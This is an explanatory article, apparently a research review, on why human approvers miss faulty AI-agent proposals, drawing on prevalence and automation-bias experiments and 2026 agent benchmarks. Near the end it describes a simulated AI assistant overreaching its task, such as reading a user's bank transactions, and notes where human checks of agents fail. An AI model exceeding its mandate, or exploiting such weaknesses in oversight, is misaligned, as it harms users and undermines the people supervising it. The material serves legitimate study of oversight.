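| 2% | Equal | 1.95 | 83% | 0.16% |
| 2% | 49 times as high | 0 | 16% | 16% |

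In the second row, β is 0.98/0.02 = 49. The natural logarithm of 49 is about 3.89, and dividing it by 2 gives 1.95.

Even with a miss rate of 83%, this approver is following the right policy if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Out of 1,000 proposals, 20 of them faulty, the approver would make about 18 mistakes. An approver who kept the criterion at 0 would catch 13 or 14 more faults but make about 159 mistakes in total, nearly all by blocking sound repairs.

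The answer changes if misses are much worse than false alarms. Suppose that blocking a sound repair prolongs an outage by 10 minutes and approving a faulty one causes 490 minutes of trouble. The strict approver would now cause about 135 hours of trouble per 1,000 proposals, and the one with a criterion of 0 would cause about 52. So becoming stricter when faults are rare is a mistake only if the approver goes further than the harm from each kind of error justifies.

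Better discrimination would also reduce misses. With a d′ of 3.7 instead of 2, an approver following the best equal-cost policy at 2% prevalence would miss about 21% of faults instead of 83%. Clearer evidence or better knowledge of the system could improve an approver's discrimination.

#### Do people shift too far?

In Fleck and Mitroff's study, participants' criterion rose by 0.78 as prevalence fell from 50% to 2%. With their d′ of 3.74 and equal costs, the formula gives an ideal shift of 3.89/3.74, or 1.04. By this rough comparison, participants shifted their criterion only about three-quarters as far as they should have.

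They were still too strict at 2% prevalence because they had already been too strict at 50%, where their criterion was 0.59 and the ideal was 0. At 2% the ideal was 1.04, with which they would have missed about 20% of the tools instead of 31%. Their choices at 2% make sense only if a false alarm was about 3.4 times as bad as a miss, but Fleck and Mitroff had told them that it was imperative not to miss any tools.

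Early stopping can also look like a stricter criterion when the criterion is calculated from error rates, because a person who never looks at part of a picture will miss targets there, whatever their standard of evidence. But early stopping alone doesn't fit these results well. If participants had only skipped about 23% of each low-prevalence picture, their miss rate would have risen from 10% to 31%, but they would also have made roughly 50 false alarms on those trials, rather than the six or so they made. This suggests that they did become stricter about what they reported.

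People may do better when rewards and penalties are explicit. In *Homo economicus in visual search*, Koch and Perona (2009) rewarded and penalized people for their answers while varying how often targets appeared. People detected a smaller share of targets when targets were rarer, but their choices came close to maximizing their expected reward. This conclusion depends on an adjustment for how people perceived the rewards, which gives the model some freedom to fit their choices. On-call engineers rarely have such clear penalties. Everyone notices when an outage lasts ten minutes longer, but the harm from a hidden fault may not be known for weeks.

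### How feedback changes the criterion

The formulas assume that reviewers know how common targets are. In practice, people have to estimate this, and how they do so depends on whether they find out if their answers were right.

Without feedback, people can start counting more things as targets when targets become rare, as David Levari and colleagues found when they asked people to sort coloured dots. This prevalence-induced concept change also appeared when people looked for threatening faces and unethical scientific experiments. Judging experiments is a little closer to reviewing a proposed fix, because both involve deciding whether a plan is acceptable.

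Lyu, Levari and colleagues then tested the same people with and without feedback in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021). Each dot appeared for half a second. Half of the first 200 dots were from the blue end of the scale, but only 10% of the next 400 were. The 51 people in the analysis became less willing to call a dot blue when they got feedback and more willing when they didn't. Their sensitivity hardly changed in either case.

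Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with and without feedback were correcting for different things. Without feedback, people can keep track only of their own answers. They notice that they keep saying "not blue", suspect that they have become too strict, and start accepting more doubtful dots. With feedback, they can see their mistakes. When targets are rare, most of those mistakes are false alarms, so anyone trying to make fewer mistakes would become stricter. An approver with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0 makes equal numbers of misses and false alarms at 50% prevalence, but at 2% prevalence, false alarms make up 98% of the mistakes.

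The results also count against the idea that these misses are only hasty keypresses. With feedback, people sometimes rejected even the bluest dots when blue was rare. Hasty keypresses should have caused these errors just as often without feedback, but people who began without feedback didn't show this pattern.

A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that the order of the sessions mattered. People who had feedback first stayed strict after it stopped and showed no widening.

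The widening is less reliable outside simple sorting tasks. In a study of road hazards by Song and Wolfe, which Caruso and colleagues describe, rarity made people miss more hazards only when they received feedback. People without feedback were more willing to report a hazard than people with it, but rarity did not reliably increase that willingness. Fingerprint examiners also showed the low-prevalence effect with feedback and no effect in either direction without it, according to Lyu and colleagues. In visual search, Cox found that people without feedback raised more false alarms when targets were rarer, but didn't miss fewer targets. They also didn't stop searching any sooner, so feedback may affect the quitting threshold as well as the criterion.

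#### What does an approver find out?

An on-call approver is somewhere between these two conditions. After most approvals, the service recovers and the team closes the incident, which seems to confirm that the approver was right. Approvers find out about their mistakes much less consistently.

How this affects the criterion depends on why feedback makes people stricter. Lyu and colleagues emphasize feedback about false alarms, which approvers often don't get. If that is the main reason, approvers might shift less than people in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues put more weight on constant confirmation that nothing was there, which approvers get a lot of. On this view, a long run of resolved incidents would make approvers stricter even if nobody told them about a false alarm.

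No experiment described here has reproduced this mixture of quick confirmations and late discovery of faults. Lyu and colleagues say that researchers still need to test delayed and incomplete feedback. Caruso and colleagues point to evidence that delay disrupts the learning people do without noticing but leaves deliberate learning intact. This disruption might weaken the low-prevalence effect for approvers who learn of a fault days later. But an approver can also remember that the agent was right the last 50 times, and most of those confirmations came within minutes.

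Approvers probably resemble people who get feedback more than people who get none, so they are more likely to become too reluctant to call something a fault than too quick to do so. Careful checking early on could add to this reluctance. If a team follows up every recommendation during the agent's first few weeks and finds almost nothing wrong, its engineers may keep the same high criterion after the follow-up ends, as people did in the experiment with shapes.

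### Is it just fatigue?

The low-prevalence effect is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare than when they are common. It is different from the vigilance decrement, which is a decline in detection as a person spends longer on watch. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025), in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, describe the decrement as a robust finding in continuous monitoring.

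In the 1960s, Peter Colquhoun and Alan Baddeley asked people to watch a series of circle patterns and respond when one circle was slightly larger than the others. People missed more of the larger circles when they were rarer. Someone doing this task for an hour could miss many of them from the start because they are rare, then miss even more as the hour goes on.

The two effects can also look alike in the data. *Time on Task Effects During Interactive Visual Search* reports two experiments with 695 people, who answered faster and said "absent" more often as the session went on. People who don't know at the start that targets are rare could do the same without getting tired, as they learn how seldom targets appear.

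Being good at staying alert doesn't seem to protect people much against missing rare targets. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a vigilance test were on average only 0.13 standard deviations better at finding rare targets, after allowing for the other measures. People who were one standard deviation better at finding common targets were 0.60 standard deviations better at finding rare ones.

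Approvers usually review proposals as they arrive, sometimes hours apart, rather than watching a screen continuously. This makes a classic vigilance decrement less likely, although an approver woken at night may still be tired. But what approvers have learned about the agent lasts from one shift to the next. After months of sound proposals, even a well-rested engineer could miss the lagging replica in the first decision of the day.

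## What happens when an automated aid that is usually right gives a wrong diagnosis?

Unlike someone searching a picture, an approver starts with an answer from an AI agent, and the agent's good record is a sensible reason to check less. When the agent is wrong, the approver also has to rule out a specific false explanation. For example, the agent might attribute slow payments to a surge in traffic when the real cause is a new release that is filling up memory.

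Psychologists studied this problem in pilots and control-room operators long before AI agents existed. They use "complacency" to mean checking an automated system too little to catch its failures, and "automation bias" to mean giving its recommendations more weight than the available evidence warrants. Following a wrong recommendation is a commission error, so approving a faulty proposal is both a commission error and a miss.

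Complacency and automation bias are hard to separate in practice. An engineer who approves a restart without looking at the memory graph has both checked too little and accepted the agent's word in place of evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention plays a central role in each.

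### Watching a machine that seldom fails

The early experiments were about monitoring. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a flight simulation on a PC for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

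After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the failures it missed than people using one whose reliability varied. Some of the constant routines were unreliable, so this result is better evidence about the effect of predictability than about the effect of rare failures, although it is sometimes cited as evidence that people stop watching reliable machines.

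The result also depended on how busy people were. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the routine's reliability varied. Parasuraman and Manzey likewise conclude that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. An engineer who reads alerts while answering colleagues' questions during an outage is in that position.

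Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, included only one automation failure in each half-hour session. People who also had to steer and manage fuel were worse at noticing this failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when they had no automation. They were also more likely to catch the failure when it occurred in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

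That decline could come from the growing run of trouble-free minutes or from time spent watching, since the two increase together. A separate group's performance on a simple visual vigilance task declined in the same way, which suggests that time spent watching was at least part of the reason. People whose only task was to monitor the engines caught the failure equally well early and late.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, came closer to testing rarity itself. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures, and the experimenters varied the monitored system's reliability. The more reliable it was, the more people trusted it and the worse they monitored it. Monitoring was severely impaired at realistic levels of reliability, and it got worse as participants gained experience with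 the system and when the displays were more demanding to read. In the dissertation behind that paper, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, Bailey (2004) also found that people who reported more trust in automation monitored less well overall.

This looks a lot like the low-prevalence effect, because people missed more failures when failures were rarer. But the participants also had to fly an aircraft, whereas someone searching a picture for a hammer has no other task. If a system rarely fails, it makes sense to spend less time watching it and more time flying, and that alone would increase misses.

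Automation doesn't harm performance in every task. The results of one air traffic control simulation did not support the experimenters' prediction that people would be less alert and detect fewer conflicts between aircraft when they had a computer aid that occasionally failed.

A person monitoring automation, such as a pilot, has to notice without being prompted that it has missed something. But an engineer approving a remediation proposal is asked for a decision and can take a moment to check the proposal first.

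### A simulator that resembles an approval queue

The closest laboratory match to approving a fix is AutoCAMS, a simulator of a spacecraft's life-support system that psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology have used in a series of experiments. The simulated system normally keeps oxygen, pressure and other conditions within range by itself, but sometimes a valve leaks or a sensor breaks.

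When a fault occurs, a red alarm comes on and an automated aid diagnoses the cause. In the most automated version, the operator confirms the diagnosis with a click and the aid carries out the whole repair, which takes 60 seconds. If the diagnosis was wrong, the alarm stays red and the operator has to control the affected part by hand until the right repair is complete.

Before confirming the diagnosis, the operator can check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent history. Each stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds. Two to four readings are enough to verify most diagnoses. For the most complex ones, the operator also has to adjust the system and see how it responds. Meanwhile, the operator has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on a connection icon that appears about twice a minute.

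An approver deciding whether to restart the payment service would be in a similar situation. The failover to a lagging replica is slightly different, because the agent is right about what broke and wrong only about the repair.

Hiding the readings lets the researchers record what people look at, much as an eye tracker does in a picture search. They work out in advance which readings are needed to verify each diagnosis. If a diagnosis needs four readings and the operator opens three before confirming it, the checking score is 75%. The researchers average these scores over the malfunctions that the aid diagnosed correctly to measure how thoroughly each person checked before the aid gave a wrong diagnosis.

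At the end of the session, the aid gives one wrong diagnosis, and the researchers count how many participants confirm it. A figure of 40% means that 40% of participants missed that one error. It does not measure how many wrong diagnoses a particular person would miss over a year.

### Operators with and without the aid

The first experiment in Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, included a group with no aid, which helps show how much of this error is due to the aid and how much to the difficulty of the problem. All 56 participants were engineering students who had first learned to diagnose the malfunctions by hand. Fourteen continued to do so. The other 42 had an aid that gave a diagnosis, and for some of them it also listed the repair steps or carried them out. The experimenters told these students that the aid was very reliable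 but not perfect, and explicitly warned them to check its diagnoses.

The aid diagnosed 18 malfunctions correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students who had the aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without an aid got the same malfunction wrong, so most of the students who followed the aid could probably have diagnosed it correctly on their own.

Even so, the students did better with the aid. They identified nearly 100% of the other malfunctions correctly, compared with about 91% for the unaided group over the same period. Across all 19 malfunctions, students with the aid made about two wrong diagnoses per 100, and students without it made about nine. If students always missed 43% of the aid's wrong diagnoses, the aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before its users did as badly as the unaided group. As with the better agent in the invented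 queue, a high miss rate can accompany fewer errors overall.

The three versions of the aid led to similar rates of commission error, between 36% and 50%, though with 14 students per group, only a very large difference would be likely to show. The versions did affect how much work people put into checking. Students whose aid carried out the repair identified malfunctions in about 21 seconds on average, compared with about 28 seconds for the other two groups. With the most complex malfunctions, they also left out more of the necessary checks. They usually opened the readings but did not adjust the system to see what happened.

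This suggests a risk for approval queues, where the agent also does the repair and some checks take effort. An engineer can look at a graph of memory use in a few seconds, but it takes much longer to send traffic back to the previous release and see whether memory use falls. The students tended to drop that kind of check.

All the students who had an aid gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening about 93% of the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues interpret this as learning to check efficiently, which is probably right. An approver could similarly learn that replication lag is the only number that matters for a failover and ignore the rest of the page. This works when lag is the only danger, but fails when a failover is dangerous for some other reason.

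### After the aid has failed once

The largest AutoCAMS experiment asked whether people become more careful once they have seen the aid make a mistake. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, divided 88 engineering students into four groups of 22. All used the version of the aid that carries out repairs. Half of the students met a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session and half did not. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before the wrong one that counted. (The second experiment in the 2012 paper reports these same 88 students, so it is not a replication.)

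This is how many people followed the final wrong diagnosis:

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had never seen the aid fail | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 22 (14%) | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Had seen one wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

People who had already seen the aid fail were much less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis from it. The evidence is moderate because it rests on 11 people. Reichenbach and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which gives a less than 3% chance of a gap this large if early failures made no difference. An exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 5%.

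The students' checking habits are consistent with this. Of the two groups that worked with the aid for two hours, the students who had seen it fail at the start opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0%. Neither figure declined reliably during the session.

These students' trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking carefully even after they trusted the aid again. If engineers are similar, a survey of how much they trust the agent would be a poor measure of how well they check it.

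How long the protection lasts is less clear. Nearly all of the difference in commission errors came from the short sessions, where six people who had not experienced an early failure made the error, compared with none of those who had. After 20 correct diagnoses, the counts were three and two. The checking scores suggest that an early failure still had some effect after two hours, but the error counts provide almost no evidence of this.

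#### Does a longer run of correct diagnoses make things worse?

Reichenbach and colleagues expected people to make more commission errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. They reasoned that each correct diagnosis builds trust, that trust reduces checking, and that people then check even less because nothing bad has happened. But among students who had never seen the aid fail, those who had received 20 correct diagnoses made half as many commission errors as those who had received five, although the difference was not statistically significant.

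With 22 people in each group, this comparison can't rule out a modest rise in errors after the longer run. The 95% confidence interval extends from 37 percentage points fewer errors to 10 points more, so a steep rise looks unlikely over this range of run lengths.

The other AutoCAMS experiments don't show a trend with the length of the run of correct diagnoses either. Among well-rested people who had never seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis, 27% followed the first wrong one after 5 correct diagnoses, 74% after 11, 43% after 18, 14% after 20 and 44% after 36. These figures come from four experiments that differed in training and other ways, so they don't rule out an effect of run length, but they suggest that other things matter more.

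People may have already made up their minds about the aid before the count began. The experimenters had told them it was highly reliable, and it had been right every time during practice. Five more correct diagnoses may have been enough to settle their opinion. Engineers might form an opinion of an AI agent just as quickly, from a demonstration and a good first week.

Another possibility is that two hours is too short for habits to weaken. Manzey and colleagues point out that people gain experience with real automation over months and years, which laboratory studies have to compress into a few hours. An approver could easily see several hundred sound proposals before a faulty one, far more than participants see in any AutoCAMS experiment.

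### Opening the readings without taking them in

Of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis in the 2010 experiment, five had opened every reading they needed to check it. The other six had failed to check it.

To find out what had happened, Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each person had accepted or rejected the diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. The answers divide the 11 people as follows:

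| What the person did | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Did not open all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Opened them all but could not report correctly what they showed | 4 |
| Opened them all, reported the contradiction, and followed the aid anyway | 1 |

Three of the four people in the middle row said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid had been right. The flow was actually much lower. By contrast, only four of the 77 people who caught the error could not recall all the readings they had checked.

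Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", and it resembles the identification errors in picture searches. Memory could also explain it, because the questions came after people had committed to the diagnosis. Some may have seen the low flow, thought little of it, and later remembered the value that fitted their decision.

The 2012 paper's first experiment provides evidence that doesn't depend on the students' memory. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every necessary reading. While the aid was right, these 18 spent about as long on each reading as the students who later caught the error. When the aid was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down sharply, as if something had seemed odd, while those who followed the aid kept to their usual pace. This fits the idea that they were opening the readings without really checking them.

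Outright deference to the aid was rare in the 2010 experiment. Only one person in 88 knowingly set aside contradictory evidence, and he couldn't clearly explain why. Most commission errors came from people who lacked the evidence or had not absorbed it.

An approval system that records whether the engineer opened the memory graph would catch the first of these problems but not the second. An engineer who has seen the same gentle slope before every restart for six months could open the graph and fail to notice that today's slope is steep, and the system would still record a complete check.

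Among people who erred, the share who had opened all the relevant readings seems to depend on the experiment. It was 61% in the 2012 paper's first experiment and 45% in the 2010 one, but only about 20% in an earlier experiment with the same simulator.

### What failures in training teach

That earlier experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), tested whether practice with an unreliable aid makes people more careful in general. Twenty-four engineering students were trained to use the aid on ten malfunctions, and one was excluded for not following the instructions. The aid raised the alarm every time for half of the students, but for the other half it failed to raise it for two malfunctions, and the experimenter made sure they found out. All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it.

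In the test that followed, the aid handled nine malfunctions correctly and then failed to raise the alarm for the tenth. This malfunction was overlooked by 80% of the students who had only been warned about failures, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The second group had also checked the readings more often while everything seemed normal, about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

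One real failure closed most of the gap between the two groups. When the aid missed another alarm three malfunctions later, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second overlooked it.

None of this helped with wrong diagnoses. Both groups opened only about 60% of the readings relevant to checking a diagnosis. When the aid gave a wrong one, 74% of the students followed it (later papers report 75%). The proportion was almost the same in both groups. By then, the aid had twice failed to raise the alarm during the test, so every student had already worked with an aid that made mistakes.

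What people learn from a failure in training seems to be specific to that type of failure. Bahner and colleagues describe earlier work in which wrong diagnoses during training had the opposite effects. People then checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the readings more often when the aid was silent. Manzey and colleagues report an overall commission error rate of 21% in another 2008 experiment, which had 24 participants and also used wrong diagnoses in training. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it.

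Engineers already know many ways monitoring tools fail. If the Berlin results carry over, an engineer who once missed a problem because an alert didn't fire will watch the alerts more closely, but won't necessarily check the agent's proposals more carefully. Similarly, someone who has seen the agent misread a log might check its reading of logs but still accept its failovers. Bahner and colleagues didn't test such fine distinctions, but they recommend that training cover failures of each function the operator relies on.

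The students' earlier checking habits predicted who would follow the wrong diagnosis. Those who spotted the error had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine malfunctions, while those who followed the diagnosis had opened 49%. Some careful checkers were fooled as well. A team could therefore learn something about its risk from how thoroughly engineers check sound proposals, without waiting for a faulty one.

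Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in their review that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The AutoCAMS results are consistent with the conclusion about instructions, since every participant had been told to check and many still made the error. Showing people an actual wrong diagnosis worked better than warning them. Probe trials, which insert known faults among real cases, apply a similar idea to everyday work.

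### Tired operators

Outages happen at night, so it matters whether tired people are more willing to accept an aid's diagnosis. The Berlin group gave 32 engineering students two long sessions with AutoCAMS a week apart, one during the day and one between 4 and 8 in the morning, after being awake for more than 20 hours. The aid diagnosed every malfunction correctly until the end of the second session, when it gave a wrong diagnosis. For half of the students this second session was the daytime one, and for the other half it was the night one.

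Seven of the 16 daytime students (44%) followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with one of the 16 tired students (6%). The tired students, who worked at night, had also checked more thoroughly beforehand. They opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the daytime students, and took about three seconds longer over each decision.

The tired students seem to have known that they were impaired and compensated for it, although the researchers had thought that tired people might save effort by relying on the aid. As a result, the students rated the work as more effortful and responded more slowly to the connection icon. Students who had used the most automated aid also had more trouble at night when the experimenters took it away and they had to diagnose malfunctions by hand again.

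This is encouraging, but on-call engineers work under different conditions. The students had stayed up for an experiment and had little to do except the task. An engineer paged at 3 a.m. has just woken up, and clicking Approve is the quickest way back to bed. With 16 people in each group, the size of the difference is also very uncertain. Still, the result gives a reason to doubt that fatigue alone makes people defer to automation, and it suggests that a quiet afternoon may be riskier than it seems.

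The daytime students also provide the best sign in these experiments that checking can decline over time. Those who later made the error opened fewer readings as the session progressed. By the time the wrong diagnosis appeared, they were opening about 62% of the necessary readings, while those who caught it opened all of them. So the average amount of checking can stay stable even when a minority of people are checking less.

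### Rarity, wrong advice and workload

An operator may follow a wrong diagnosis for at least three reasons: wrong diagnoses are rare, the aid gave a misleading answer, and the operator is busy. The experiments isolate some of these causes better than others.

The effect of misleading advice is the best established. In the 2012 experiment, 43% of people with an aid got the critical malfunction wrong, compared with 7% of people without one. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, made a more exact comparison in a similar process-control simulation. After several trials in which the aid worked perfectly, it gave one group wrong advice and another group no advice. Both failures were unexpected after a run of successes, so the difference in their effects can't be due to one being rarer than the other.

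Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. People whose aid disappeared took longer to reach a diagnosis and were somewhat less accurate, but they knew they had to work it out themselves. Wickens and colleagues conclude that an aid should tell people when it is less confident. In an approval queue, an agent that stops and reports that it can't explain an outage would probably do less damage than one that offers a plausible wrong explanation.

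The effect of workload is less certain. In the flight simulations, people monitored automation well when they had nothing else to do. Everyone in the AutoCAMS experiments had extra tasks, so we don't know how many would have caught the wrong diagnosis with their full attention on it. The sleep experiment suggests that priorities matter as well as the amount of work, because the tired students kept up their checking and did worse on a less important task instead.

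Rarity is the hardest factor to isolate. A test of the low-prevalence effect would give one group an aid that is wrong half the time and another group an aid that is wrong 2% of the time, then compare how often they missed the same wrong diagnoses. None of the AutoCAMS experiments did this. The nearest comparison is between wrong diagnoses after 5 correct ones and wrong diagnoses after 20, and both are rare by the standards of the picture searches.

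People would soon stop listening to an aid that was wrong half the time, so its bad advice would no longer mislead them. When errors become rarer, people expect them less and also find the aid's advice more persuasive. In a picture search, only the first effect can occur. The laboratory figures on prevalence could therefore understate how much approvers' miss rates will rise as agents improve.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the criterion. Students with an aid almost never rejected a correct diagnosis, which would fit equally well with a very strict criterion for calling the aid wrong or with an ability to tell right from wrong diagnoses perfectly well whenever they paid attention to the readings. Each person saw only one wrong diagnosis, so there is no way to calculate which explanation is right. The post-error interviews fit the second explanation better, since only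 one of the 11 people who erred knew that the evidence contradicted the aid. Approvers who err for that reason need to notice what is on the page, rather than be persuaded to click Deny more readily.

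## What do we know about people checking AI agents' fixes and decisions?

The low-prevalence effect can be a serious problem in an approval queue only if faulty proposals are rare, and in tests published in 2026 they often weren't. Even the strongest agents in the largest comparison misdiagnosed more than one incident in ten, and others did much worse. People have also let through a large share of AI mistakes in experiments where mistakes were common, so rarity can't be the only reason an approver would miss a fault.

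### How often are AI agents wrong?

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, gave several models the same 90 incidents, drawn from eight public datasets. The agents received a system's measurements, logs and other records from before and during each incident, and had to name the component at fault. A random guess would have been right about 5.5% of the time. These are the results for four models running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

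| Model | First answer was correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69% |

Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that they tested with other software, scored between 60% and 71%. They could not afford to test Anthropic's stronger models, Opus and Fable, so the best agents may do better. On the other hand, they left out incidents that had several faults at once or whose records showed no sign of the fault, and on-call engineers get those too.

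Asking the agent to try again would not have helped much. When Bi and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol three times, its results differed between runs on only 7% to 8% of incidents, so most of its mistakes must have recurred every time. If an agent's first answer is wrong, an approver who asks it again will usually get the same wrong answer.

Agents are less accurate when they have to give a fuller answer. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, counted a diagnosis as correct only if it also gave the fault's type and start time, where the dataset recorded them. GPT-5.5 in Codex was correct 51% of the time, and 66% with added software that let it keep lessons from earlier incidents on the same system. On data from a large cloud provider, the same software raised average accuracy across six model-agent combinations from 24% to 74%, though these two figures are rough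 because the test probably contained only about 18 incidents.

An agent can diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend a poor fix. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) planted ten faults in a test system and had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 diagnose them and recommend fixes. The agent named the right cause all ten times, although two diagnoses were incomplete. Only seven of its recommendations were specific and correct enough to carry out as written. In one of the other three, the agent suggested looking for a missing software image in Amazon's registry, but the image came from a different registry, Docker Hub.

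*Between the Commits* (2026) reports error rates for code changes in a software project written entirely by AI. About 10% of the agents' root-cause diagnoses contained errors. Codex's proposed fixes were accurate 90.5% of the time, and Claude's 79.4%. Both accuracy figures are probably too low, because they count unadopted fixes as inaccurate.

None of this measures the share of proposals that would do harm, which is what an approver needs to know. A restart based on a wrong diagnosis may waste only a minute, while the failover to a lagging replica would lose orders even if the diagnosis is correct. Harmful proposals could therefore be less or more common than wrong diagnoses.

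Suppose about 13% of the agent's proposals are faulty, which is the error rate of the best agents in the table. The low-prevalence effect might already be raising the approver's miss rate, since the miss rate in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment rose from 10% to 19% as prevalence fell from 50% to 10%. But an approver who missed 19% of the faults would let through about 25 faulty proposals per 1,000, three times as many as got through from the better agent in the invented queue. This team would gain more from a more accurate agent than from cutting the approver's miss rate back to 10%.

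An agent's mistakes may still be rare in the incidents a team sees most often. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from about 40% in the first of 12 batches of incidents to about 90% in the last as it learned about the systems. An agent could be almost always right about a memory leak that returns every week and often wrong about anything new. The person approving its fixes would have good reason to relax about restarts, and might miss a mistaken one.

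### What on-call engineers say and do

After testing the agent, Senja and colleagues showed some of its reports to six on-call engineers at the company where they had developed it. All six used the diagnosis to form their first idea of what had gone wrong but were wary of the recommended fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it." The engineers wanted the agent to start with read-only access and earn permission to do more.

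Senja and colleagues also write that engineers verify each command before running it, but the researchers did not measure this. They interviewed the engineers about sample reports and did not watch them handle incidents. People may also describe themselves as more careful than they are during an incident at night.

The engineers' trust in the diagnosis could also be a problem. One described a real incident in which the agent correctly reported that the system couldn't fetch a software image. An automatic clean-up rule had deleted the image, but the agent had no access to the service where that rule was kept, and its report didn't show that it lacked this access. Another engineer liked being able to judge an alert outside working hours without opening a laptop. This makes alerts much less disruptive, but someone approving a failover this way couldn't check the replication lag.

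Scoring the agent's reports was a small test of how well people spot its mistakes. Two raters scored each report independently, using written criteria, and a practising on-call engineer then reviewed their scores. In four cases, the engineer found a problem after both raters had given full marks. One problem was the command that pointed to the wrong registry. The raters weren't rushed and errors weren't especially rare, so the raters probably missed these problems because they lacked the engineer's knowledge, which in signal detection terms means their sensitivity was too low.

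Huang and colleagues describe a real incident in which checking worked. The agent listed three possible causes, and the engineer on call checked them in order. The first two were wrong and the third was right. An engineer who gets a list like this knows that most of its entries must be wrong, but has no such warning when the agent makes a single proposal with an Approve button.

No published experiment appears to have varied the share of wrong AI fixes shown to on-call engineers, or an AI's error rate for people reviewing code or checking documents, so we don't know how their miss rates change as the AI improves. Lijo varied the error rate in a document-checking task, but the reviewer was an AI model. The nearest evidence on people is Bailey and Scerbo's flight simulation, in which participants monitored a system less well when it was more reliable.

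### Missing faults that are common

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment to reviewing an AI agent's work. In it, 36 people with at least basic Python skills worked on six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, its code failed the automatic checks, so participants could see that something was wrong. In the last two, the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

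Participants left 43 of the 71 hidden defects (61%) unfixed in the work they handed in. Defects weren't rare, since a third of the tasks contained a hidden defect and two-thirds contained a defect of some kind. Some participants ran only general checks, some never produced evidence that would expose the defect, and others had the evidence but misread it. These failures resemble the search errors and identification errors people make in picture searches.

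Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their work was good. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better guide. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although the repair itself must account for some of the difference. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

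Seeing the agent fail may have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when a task the agent got right came in between. This is weak evidence, because there were few tasks and different tasks appeared in different positions. It is consistent with Fleck and Mitroff's study, in which participants slowed down after an error.

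Approvers more often decide whether to permit an action than inspect code. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this kind of decision with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were needed to do what the user had asked and seven went beyond that, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

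One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40%), even though such actions made up 39% of their decisions. They approved 94% of the necessary actions, so they could partly tell the two kinds apart.

The 40% may include some people who were happy for the assistant to do more than they had asked, as well as people who missed the error. Thirty of the 34 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call, the approval rate is 32%. Engineers might be less forgiving, because a failover that loses 900 orders is a mistake whatever the approver prefers.

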